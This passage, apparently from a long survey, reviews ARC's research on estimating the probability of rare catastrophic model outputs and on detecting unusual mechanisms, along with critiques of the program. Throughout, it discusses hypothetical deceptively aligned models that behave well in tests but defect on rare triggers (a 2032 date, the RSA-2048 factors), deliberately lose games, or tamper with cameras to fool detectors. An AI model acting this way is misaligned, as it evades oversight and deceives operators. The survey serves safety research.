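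Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues worked on a related problem at the same time. Their paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on some inputs. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to calculate x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer avoids most errors, wherever they are. The method requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, but it works even if the attacker chooses the input, which ARC's game forbids.

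Christiano and colleagues left open whether any natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggested shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, as a candidate.

The impossibility theorem depends on cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of iO. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that cryptographers believe iO exists under well-founded assumptions, although known constructions are far too inefficient for practical use. This inefficiency doesn't affect the theorem, which only requires the constructions to run in polynomial time. If someone refuted the assumptions, the theorem would no longer rule out an efficient defense, but ARC would still have to find one.

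## 2024: Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model gives a kind of output that is too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. Because an estimate can be scored by how close it is to the true probability, ARC could compare its methods with methods not based on heuristic arguments.

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures. If the model fails on one input in a billion, 100,000 runs have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a failure. The result would almost certainly look the same if the rate were one in a trillion.

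In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said the main reason to study failures this rare is that a change in the inputs can make them much more likely. Rare failures also matter because a model handles far more inputs after release than in training, and some failures would be unacceptable even once.

### A risk that training could reduce

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) imagines an AI engineering assistant, M, that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Suppose the developers also have a catastrophe detector C, a program, possibly very slow, that outputs 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If the project descriptions come from a distribution D, the risk is the probability that

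C(M(x)) = 1

for a random x from D. This is a definite number, whereas the vault problem involves informal concepts such as "diamond".

C may be too slow to check every suggestion after release, but developers can still use it in training. In adversarial training, the usual approach, a red team searches for inputs that cause catastrophic outputs, and the developers train the model until it handles those inputs safely. This gives no assurance about inputs that the red team missed, and a deceptively aligned model may behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

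ARC wanted the red team to be able to supply a distribution of inputs, D, instead of individual inputs. One algorithm would adjust D to raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, while another would adjust the model, M, to lower it. Neither algorithm would need an actual example of a catastrophe.

Hilton illustrated this with a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers can show it newspapers with false dates, but they may get the president's name wrong, which would reveal the test. They can instead use a distribution of newspapers, with the name and other unknown details filled in at random. Nearly all of these newspapers will look fake, but a few may be convincing. An estimator might find three neurons in the network that each check one detail, and calculate the probability that a newspaper from the distribution passes all three checks, without anyone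 having to produce one that does.

The estimate wouldn't need to be very accurate. A harmless assistant is extremely unlikely to design a doomsday device by accident, while a deceptive one will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. ARC therefore expected the two to have very different probabilities of catastrophe, unless the deceptive model acted only on a trigger too rare to affect any estimate.

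ARC suggested building the catastrophe detector C from a weaker, trusted AI, and giving it more time, permission to question M about its plan, and the means to run experiments. Even if C missed most catastrophes, catching a few would be enough to raise the estimate for a deceptive model. But if C could never recognize some kind of catastrophe, and M knew this, M could cause that kind without affecting the estimate. ARC did not prioritize better detectors because it considered the estimation step more likely to fail. Like safe distillation, estimating the probability of rare outputs keeps the danger of deceptive alignment but sets aside much of the difficulty of recognizing tampering.

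### Estimates from structure

The case for doing better than sampling is easiest to see when a catastrophe requires several things to happen at once. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, C outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Estimating the probability of each of the three conditions separately takes about a million runs per condition, or 3 million in total. The resulting estimate is rough, since each condition would turn up only about once, but direct sampling could not measure the probability of a catastrophe at all.

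Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimator therefore has to look for connections between the conditions in the network, which is harder than multiplying three numbers.

Cryptographic hash functions provide a more extreme example, because finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 100 zero bits, a red team would not find such an input. An estimator that uses the model's structure could still treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of misbehavior as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

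No efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every possible program, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. ARC hoped that reasonable guesses would be enough. For example, take the formula

(x₁ OR NOT x₃ OR x₄) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃ OR NOT x₅) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₄ OR x₅).

Each bracket is true for 7/8 of random inputs, so presuming independence gives an estimate of (7/8)³ ≈ 0.67, close to the true probability of 20/32 ≈ 0.63. The estimate would be much worse if someone had designed the formula to be true unusually often, so ARC wanted the estimator to use whatever information the training process had used to produce the network.

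ARC first planned to calculate the distribution of activations layer by layer through both M and C, much as in Daniels's proposal for anomaly detection. This plan loses track of how earlier layers computed their results. It also has trouble with consistency checks. The activations from a real input are always consistent with one another, and a network can check this. If the distribution includes combinations that no input could produce, the estimator may wrongly predict that some checks will fail. If it includes only combinations that some input does produce, it can give catastrophe a positive probability only if it includes activations from an input that causes one, and ARC wanted to avoid having to find such inputs. In September 2024, ARC reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events.

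### Rare words from small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on a problem simple enough to check. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Given a series of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), these models give each token in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, Wu and Hilton used the event that one particular token, such as "tree", received the highest logit.

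The inputs came from eight artificial distributions. One consisted of hexadecimal characters, another of fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and another of random English words. Inputs from a fourth began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued in capital letters. The token at each position was independent of the others, so most inputs were gibberish.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens per distribution, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The lowest of these values are rough, because an event of probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. The methods could use much less computation, equal to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually not produce even the most common target once.

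The error measure was the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two, so being wrong by a factor of ten costs the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of 0 would have an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, and fitted the constants a, b and c to known true probabilities.

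### Searching for inputs and correcting for the search

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model outputs "tree" exactly when three positions each contain a particular token, and each token has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability of "tree" is then 10⁻⁹. If the new distribution raises each token's probability to 1/2, one sample in eight produces "tree". Such an input was (1/500)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹ times as likely under the original distribution, so each occurrence is given a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁹. The estimate averages 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹, and a few hundred samples are enough to get close to it.

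In general, if p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) the new one, each sampled input that produces the target gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimate is right on average as long as q can sample every such input. But other kinds of input may also make the model produce "tree", and q may hardly ever sample them. The estimate will then usually be too low, but occasionally one of those inputs will appear and receive an enormous weight, making the estimate far too high.

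Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and works as follows:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit.
2. Average these estimates over many inputs to give each token a score s.
3. Multiply the token's original probability by exp(s/T), where T controls how strongly the scores affect the result, and rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1.
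4. Sample inputs from the new distribution and weight them by p(x)/q(x).

This misses interactions between tokens. A model might give "tree" a high logit only when the last two tokens are the same, so neither token matters by itself.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) accounts for interactions between tokens by scoring the whole input. It makes q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit. Because this distribution can't be sampled directly, the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from a method for finding jailbreak prompts.

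### Extrapolating from activations

The two activation extrapolation methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. They do not require finding an input that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference, the simpler method, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit and fits a bell curve to these differences. For example, if the target's logit is 10 below the highest on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the difference has to be five standard deviations smaller than average for the target to have the highest logit. A bell curve gives this a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. But a curve fitted mostly to ordinary inputs may be badly wrong about extreme ones.

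Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is closer to a heuristic argument. It records the model's last activations before the logits and splits each sample's activations into a part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. The split makes a and b uncorrelated, and QLD then treats them as fully independent. Any a can therefore be paired with any b, so n samples yield n² combinations. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would produce the target.

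As a small example, treat a and b as single numbers and suppose the model outputs the target when a + b is at least 8. Four samples give the pairs (5, 1), (1, 4), (0, 0) and (2, 1), none of which adds up to 8 or more. Combining each a with each b gives 16 sums, and only 5 + 4 reaches 8, so the estimate is 1/16. With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the values of a makes it possible to count the successful ones without trying them all.

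The choice of direction matters because QLD works best when a and b contribute about equally to the target. Wu and Hilton first rescaled the activations so that they varied equally in every direction. They then used the direction of the smallest change to the average activation that would make the model output the target.

### How to read the result

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average, and QLD beat the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving every target the same estimate, which is effectively what naive sampling does after the adjustment for zeros. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens. The scores also varied considerably between input distributions.

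Taken at face value, this result counted against ARC's approach. A simple presumption of independence helped, but less than searching for the rare output. ARC's post about the paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, mentions more advanced sampling methods that might have done better than the search methods tested, which the researchers didn't try because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

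The post supports this interest with the hash example, where search fails and a presumption of independence gives the right answer. It adds that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because it involves finding bad inputs and training on them. Training a model to lower an activation-based estimate could be a new way to make it safer.

Three years into the program, Hilton told an audience that black-box methods were "in the lead" but that white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, still seemed necessary in the end. Hilton also called the distinction "a little bit arbitrary", because the importance sampling methods use gradients and QLD uses only the last layer. On this view, the experiment compared good search methods with a very weak version of ARC's intended approach, which would use the intermediate layers much more.

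That is a fair reason not to give up, but not evidence that the stronger version would work. The hash example shows that search cannot succeed on every possible network, which is enough to rule out relying on search under ARC's worst-case standard. When choosing a method for an actual language model, it matters more whether trained networks contain triggers this hard to find, which the experiment doesn't address.

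The setting also differed greatly from the engineering assistant example. A developer worried about one token could block it, while a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs and actions. Wu and Hilton could have defined more complicated events, for instance by asking another language model whether a piece of code contains bugs, but their methods handled only single tokens. When an audience member raised the problem of long interactions, Hilton agreed that covering them sounded "scarily ambitious".

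ARC responded to the result by moving to simpler networks. It began with networks that have random weights, because a mechanistic estimate for a trained network has to account for everything the network has learned.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Developers today can also estimate the risk of rare failures by extrapolating from tests, without a theory of what happens inside the network. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. Even a query the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. The most dangerous queries in a test therefore provide information about risk even if every answer was safe.

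The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability and extrapolates from the ten highest. Suppose the top query in 10 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, the top query in 1,000 will reach 10⁻² and the top query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻¹, or one harmful answer in ten. Jones and colleagues justify this kind of pattern with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

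They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 AI-written queries per substance. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk for 10,000 or more. The table compares the method's average errors, in orders of magnitude, with those of a simpler method that fits one bell-shaped curve to all the test queries.

| Forecast | Extrapolating from the top ten | Curve fitted to all queries |
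|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the rest missed by more than that. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because low forecasts create false confidence. The method also predicted how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

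In another test, a red team with a fixed budget had to choose whether to write its queries with a cheap model or an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the choice made a difference of more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. This may be roughly true for ordinary misuse, in which case the method has considerable practical value. Deceptive alignment violates the assumption. If a model waits until 2032 to misbehave, its answers to earlier queries show no sign of this, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

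### Better estimates in 2026

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused Wu and Hilton's models and distributions but objected to the adjustment for zeros, because its constants depend on the true probabilities, which would be unknown when estimating a real risk. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and returned 0. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

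Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss that stays finite at 0 and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also proposed a new method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It divides the rare event into a series of easier steps:

1. Draw many sets of activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones.
2. Keep those in which the target comes closest to winning, and note what fraction they are.
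3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies at random, without letting the target fall further behind.
4. Repeat until the target wins, and multiply the fractions together.

If each round keeps one set in ten, nine rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates severely, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

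These results weaken the conclusion that search is simply better, since an activation-based method can do better when nobody adjusts the estimates using the true answers. They are less encouraging for heuristic arguments. The new method still uses only the last activations, and its fitted distribution treats their rescaled components as independent, which led to some severe underestimates on the hexadecimal inputs.

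Other researchers have improved importance sampling for a different kind of rare event, in which the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from sampling the model's answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations to make it unsafe, sample answers from the altered model, and correct for the change. They can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

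*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) changes the model's weights instead. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original so that no single sample gets an enormous weight in the estimate. The tests covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the training of the copy. On GPT-2, 128 samples from the trained copy were enough to estimate the probabilities of events rarer than 10⁻⁷ to within about 1.2 orders of magnitude in 95% of attempts.

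Such methods don't require a theory of explanation, and they have already estimated probabilities as low as those in ARC's experiment, using a much larger model than ARC did. But Yang and colleagues' method requires a training signal that increases as an answer gets closer to the rare event, and a hash-like trigger provides none. Their method also holds the prompt fixed. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032, an accurate estimate for any other prompt will be close to zero.

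## 2024–2025: Objections that the nearer problems miss the worst case

ARC chose its nearer problems because they looked easier than a full theory of explanation. David Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, questioned this advantage in a series of three posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Matolcsi argued that the simple versions of these problems leave out the hard part, which returns in the realistic versions. Matolcsi never fully understood Paul Christiano and Mark Xu's view of the plan, and warned that the posts might misrepresent it. ARC still recommended them to readers interested in the objections.

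### Harmless surprises

A detector of unusual mechanisms must flag tampering without flagging everything new. Suppose nanobots appear nowhere in the trusted cases, but after release a robber sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. The cameras show a diamond because it is still there, but it is there for an unusual reason. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition of "the same explanation" could include this defense and still exclude tampering with the cameras.

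Others at ARC agreed that a detector based only on examples would sometimes raise a false alarm over a harmless event, but they disagreed about how strange the event had to be. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected one only in more outlandish cases. They couldn't settle this because they had no algorithm to test. The answer matters in practice, since operators could tolerate a detector that was confused only by nanobots. It matters less under the worst-case standard, because ARC would need a way to tell harmless events from harmful ones however strange the circumstances.

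ARC's proposed solution relied on the idea that tampering is fragile. In an honest plan, the AI might lock the door and sound an alarm. Without the locking step, the robber may take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree, since all of them would show an empty pedestal. A dishonest plan might feed a false picture to each of two cameras. If the AI carried out only half of that plan, one camera would show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. ARC could therefore use the predictor to estimate what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its actions, and treat the plan as suspect if any subset of the actions made the cameras disagree.

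Matolcsi thought this was clever but saw several weaknesses:

- The number of selections grows exponentially. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion of them. Matolcsi expected that an efficient search could get around this.
- The AI might hire people, or build another AI, to do the tampering. Hiring them is a single action, and without it the cameras simply keep working.
- The robber might be tampering too. An honest AI would then defend both cameras, and deleting half of its defense would leave one camera showing a false picture. The detector would flag the honest AI.

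ARC had no answer to the problem of the tampering robber. For the hired tamperers, it proposed deleting parts of the explanation, such as the fact that the people will interfere with the second camera, instead of deleting actions. But an explanation of an honest defense also includes facts such as that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the predicted picture would stay consistent if one deleted that fact.

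The gravity example is the most awkward for ARC because it concerns the only version of the proposal that needs heuristic arguments. Without them, researchers can already delete parts of an input, or add noise to a model's activations, and look for signs of deception. Matolcsi considered such experiments very promising. They are useful in their own right but use little of ARC's theory.

### Betrayal for the usual reason

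Deceptive alignment creates the opposite difficulty, because the dangerous event may not look new. If a model always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run, it betrays its operators for the same reason it behaved well in training.

Xu had answered a similar objection by requiring the explanation to include the model's daily check of whether it could take over. Matolcsi was not convinced that one could set the right level of detail. A narrow definition of the usual reason would catch the betrayal but would also bring back the false alarms. The model might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal would not be entirely unprecedented.

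Christiano later offered an answer that doesn't rely on the idea of a usual reason. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing his return as executive director, he considered a chess program that decides to play some games badly. A heuristic estimator would never report that the program isn't trying. But its estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game should be lower when the program isn't trying, because any good explanation of the program's wins includes the mechanism by which trying leads to winning. Operators of a more dangerous system could ask the estimator how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated.

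This turns a vague question into one with a numerical answer. It works only if investigators could eventually observe some evidence of the betrayal. Christiano called the approach "far from bulletproof" because an AI might take over in a way that an investigation would miss. The vault problem therefore remains, although the approach deals with a model that simply waits for its chance.

ARC's other way of avoiding a definition of "unusual" was safe distillation, which uses a slow trusted model to determine the right answer. Matolcsi argued that this helps less than it seems to. If the slow model searches every possible continuation of a chess game and the fast one is a neural network that plays well, they will often choose the same move, but the network's activations won't correspond to any part of the search. It is unclear what would explain their agreement, or how an explanation would reveal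 that the network was about to lose on purpose. Real trusted models would be less extreme, but they might reason in long chains of text or look things up online, while the fast model answers in a single pass.

### Correlations that the model doesn't contain

Low probability estimation avoids these arguments about definitions, because the probability of a rare output is a specific number. But some of the information needed to calculate it may lie outside the model.

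Matolcsi imagined an AI that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that all three occur together is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

But people who write extremely unkind prompts may also care less about the truth. If one in ten of the extremely untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, 2.5 million times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts would still have about an 80% chance of containing none with all three properties. The correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so analyzing the network's weights isn't guaranteed to reveal it.

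ARC's position was that an estimator needs only the information the model has. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, that correlation is encoded somewhere in its weights and the estimator should use it. A model that hasn't learned the correlation can't use it to plan anything. Matolcsi considered this reasonable as a defense against deceptive alignment. But it makes the estimates much less useful in practice, because a model usually has no information about how often users will provoke it into some odd failure. A developer who wants to predict next month's failure rate needs the correlation whether or not the model has learned it.

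Matolcsi also found it unclear what it means for an estimator to know as much as the model. One example is the probability that a chatbot, prompted with ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A response could reach that sentence in countless ways, and if the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what is online. ARC would not need a precise figure, only one as good as the model's own. But if that means the probability that a deceptive model assigns to its opportunity when it makes its plans, extracting it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

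### A trigger too rare to train against

ARC's plan to train a model against these estimates doesn't require the estimates to match real failure rates. Matolcsi liked the plan and thought researchers could usefully try it with much simpler tools. The ambitious version requires someone to describe a distribution in which every input looks realistic and some unknown input is dangerous. The estimator must also stay accurate while the model is trained to lower its estimates, or the model may learn to get low estimates without behaving safely.

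An example that Christiano had used for years shows how the method could fail even with a perfect estimator. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody knows. A model could behave well until the two primes appear in its input, then attempt a coup. It could recognize them without having them stored, by multiplying pairs of numbers in its input and checking whether the product is RSA-2048. Someone will probably have enough computing power to find the primes one day, and the model could attempt the coup then.

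No distribution that developers construct before that day will give the correct primes more than a tiny probability. Guessing among primes of the right size would produce them with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. An accurate estimator would output roughly that number, which would have almost no effect on training. ARC expected to need a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation for triggers this rare, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

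This objection is especially damaging because ARC had used a very similar example, a trigger based on a hash function, to argue for its approach. Knowing that such a trigger is extremely improbable doesn't help a developer whose model will one day encounter it. That developer needs to know what the model would do if its check succeeded. Christiano hopes explanations will help researchers find certain failures by identifying the assumptions that good behavior depends on and then violating them. That would address the RSA example more directly than a probability does, but the explanation would have to do more than low probability estimation was meant to require.

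### Facts with no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi was most worried about a problem that affects both applications. After "Barack", the language model GPT-2 outputs "Obama". One could explain this by the election of 2008, the economic conditions that led to it, and so on back to the Big Bang, but none of that is inside GPT-2. Within the model, it is a brute fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data. ARC calls a fact like this an empirical regularity.

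If an explanation may include brute facts, it needs some limit on which ones. Otherwise it could accept as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, which could conceal deceptive alignment. While Matolcsi was at ARC, researchers wanted to use a scoring rule and a computing budget rather than a strict limit. The rule would reward the search for explanations when it explained important things, and the budget would be some fraction of the compute used to train the model. The search would start with the most important and most easily explained behavior, and researchers hoped it would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

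Capacity allocation is the problem of deciding how to use this budget. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them. But if the scoring rule rewarded such derivations, the search might use its budget to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. The rule must still reward the search for breaking down "the model behaves nicely in tests" into "the model wants power" and "behaving nicely in tests helps it get power", if that is how the model reasons. Matolcsi doubted that a rule could reward this breakdown without also rewarding the rediscovery of physics.

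ARC had hoped to search backward through the model from the output of a catastrophe detector. This might find the parts relevant to catastrophes and ignore the rest, but ARC had no method for tracing the output backward.

Explanations that involve other agents raise another problem. A person who expects to find food in a shop tomorrow usually can't say which truck will deliver it. The best short explanation is that the staff want to fill the shelves and are good at their jobs. Explanations of this kind seem unavoidable in a world full of people and AI systems. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond and is good at its job" explains the picture equally well whether the AI is protecting the diamond or faking the picture. Matolcsi never learned how much of an explanation could take this form.

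The plan also had a practical difficulty. ARC intended to build the explanation alongside the model from the start of training, when a language model only learns to predict text. The explanation of good text prediction would have to be general enough to be adapted later to explain anything else the model does. If a developer only trained an old model further, ARC would have missed the start of training. Matolcsi believed that ARC considered this possibly fatal, and that it might have to ask the developer to start from scratch.

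One defender of the plan replied that gradient descent already solves a similar allocation problem. Nobody specifies which facts the model should memorize and which it should derive, but as training reduces its errors, the model somehow ends up storing "Obama" as a fact and learning more general rules for other things. A well-chosen scoring rule for explanations might make the same choices, and so treat a fact as basic only if the model stores it as one. The rule would then not treat deception as basic, because a model derives it.

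Matolcsi thought the analogy left out the hardest part. Gradient descent succeeds because it only has to make the model perform well, and it may produce a deceptive model in the process. The search for explanations must reliably uncover deception even when the deception contributes nothing to performance, while ignoring the many other details that also contribute nothing.

Brute facts would remain even if ARC defined the probability of a catastrophe purely mathematically, using one neural network to generate inputs from random numbers and another to detect catastrophes. Somebody would have to train the generator on real data, and its weights would contain the same brute facts. One ARC researcher first hoped to postpone the problem, then concluded that Matolcsi was "basically right" that no realistic application could avoid it. The researcher still expected the problem to become clearer once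 ARC had a working notion of explanation, but now wanted to study the problem and that notion in parallel to some extent.

### The reply of 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) noted in 2026 that Matolcsi's posts predate much of what it now considers central. That year, someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, answered the posts with a much bolder position. ARC no longer accepts brute facts in a system that consists entirely of computation. It expects to explain everything in such a system, and uses empirical regularities only for data from an unknown source.

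For example, ARC used to think that an explanation might have to accept the value of a queen in chess, about nine pawns, as a brute fact. That was alarming because someone could then accept the model's honesty in the same way. But the rules of chess and the programs that play it are pure computation. Suppose losing its queen makes one program 96.2% less likely to beat another. ARC now thinks it should be possible to derive this figure from the rules and the two programs, more accurately than by playing games with the same amount of computation.

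The new position also changes how ARC treats capacity allocation. The heuristic estimator now has a computing budget m, written

Gₘ(X | π),

where X is the quantity and π is the argument, as before. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of about a trillion parameters that captures all the structure training has added. The estimator could then answer typical questions about the network, though a very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. Unimportant details don't have to go into π at all. If someone asks about them, the estimator deals with them by using more computation. The search for π therefore doesn't have to decide which behavior is worth explaining.

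An explanation of a real model still has to include facts about the world, such as that a calculator gives correct results. The reply proposes learning these facts from data, much as the model does, and preferring the simplest ones that can be used to derive the model's behavior. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the model, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that prefers simple facts would therefore not adopt the latter if it could derive the same behavior from simpler ones.

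The Alignment Research Center (ARC) refuses to learn about the model by sampling but argues that it is safe to learn about the world this way. Its reason is that training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the facts of nature to do this. This argument is convincing for the weather or for how often people ask for help with homework, but less convincing for text written by attackers or by other AI systems.

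These answers address Matolcsi's main objection better than the earlier ones did. ARC no longer needs to decide which facts about the model deserve an explanation, and it has a reason not to accept good behavior as a brute fact. It still has to choose which facts about the data to learn, and has spent less time on this. The reply also acknowledges that the changes make the plan more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. In 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. If ARC fails to explain them, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the unexplained part an empirical regularity.

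ARC claims less about other agents in its reply. If an AI builds a second AI, both the operators and the first AI may be unsure whether the second is aligned. ARC promises only that an aligned AI will have the same methods for aligning its successors as human researchers have, not that it will succeed. This limits what the plan covers, but doesn't explain how to detect tampering that an AI has delegated to another agent.

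Explaining everything computational also doesn't remove the worry that some true statements have no short explanation. Matolcsi gave the Hadamard conjecture as a possible example of such a statement. It says that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had overlooked its explanation. Matolcsi called this an awkward foundation for a plan to align AI.

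### Too much weight on independence

The critic of ARC's 2024 overview questioned an earlier step, the decision to base the whole plan on heuristic arguments. The critic liked the study of independence assumptions and thought that flagging unusual behavior might be useful. But the critic argued that a better theory of independence would not necessarily reveal which explanation of a network is correct, and that ARC had only loose analogies to suggest it would. The critic compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's belief that all of physics can be built on cellular automata (simple programs that update a grid of cells), which a person can doubt while still finding cellular automata interesting.

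The critic wanted ARC to start with concrete cases, such as how an image network recognizes the random texture of a cat's fur. ARC had not proposed which parts of that calculation an explanation should treat as independent, and the critic thought a healthy research program would at least have some guesses.

Hilton retreated to less specific versions of the idea, but he also replied that the main alternative, explaining networks in ordinary language, was unproven too. Interpretability researchers had explained parts of networks this way, but their explanations had seldom helped them beat simpler methods at practical tasks. He also argued that theory and experiments tend to fail for different reasons, so both are worth doing, and experiments already receive far more effort. Finally, he pointed out that gradient descent is a simple procedure that builds very complicated networks in small steps,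 so a similar procedure might build explanations of them, even if those are too complicated for a person to follow.

The critic answered that usefulness is the wrong test for a young science. By that standard, Darwin would have deserved no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. This is a fair defense of interpretability, but it applies equally well to ARC's early work.

The critic also challenged the worst-case standard itself, arguing that a theory of neural networks could rely on some assumptions and still be robust. A theory of alignment should not rely on assumptions that fail after the slightest change, such as a certain parameter being exactly zero, because training could easily break them. But some assumptions survive any small change, and people would notice a change large enough to break them. Much of modern physics relies on assumptions of this kind. A theory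 without any assumptions has to cover networks that no training process would ever produce.

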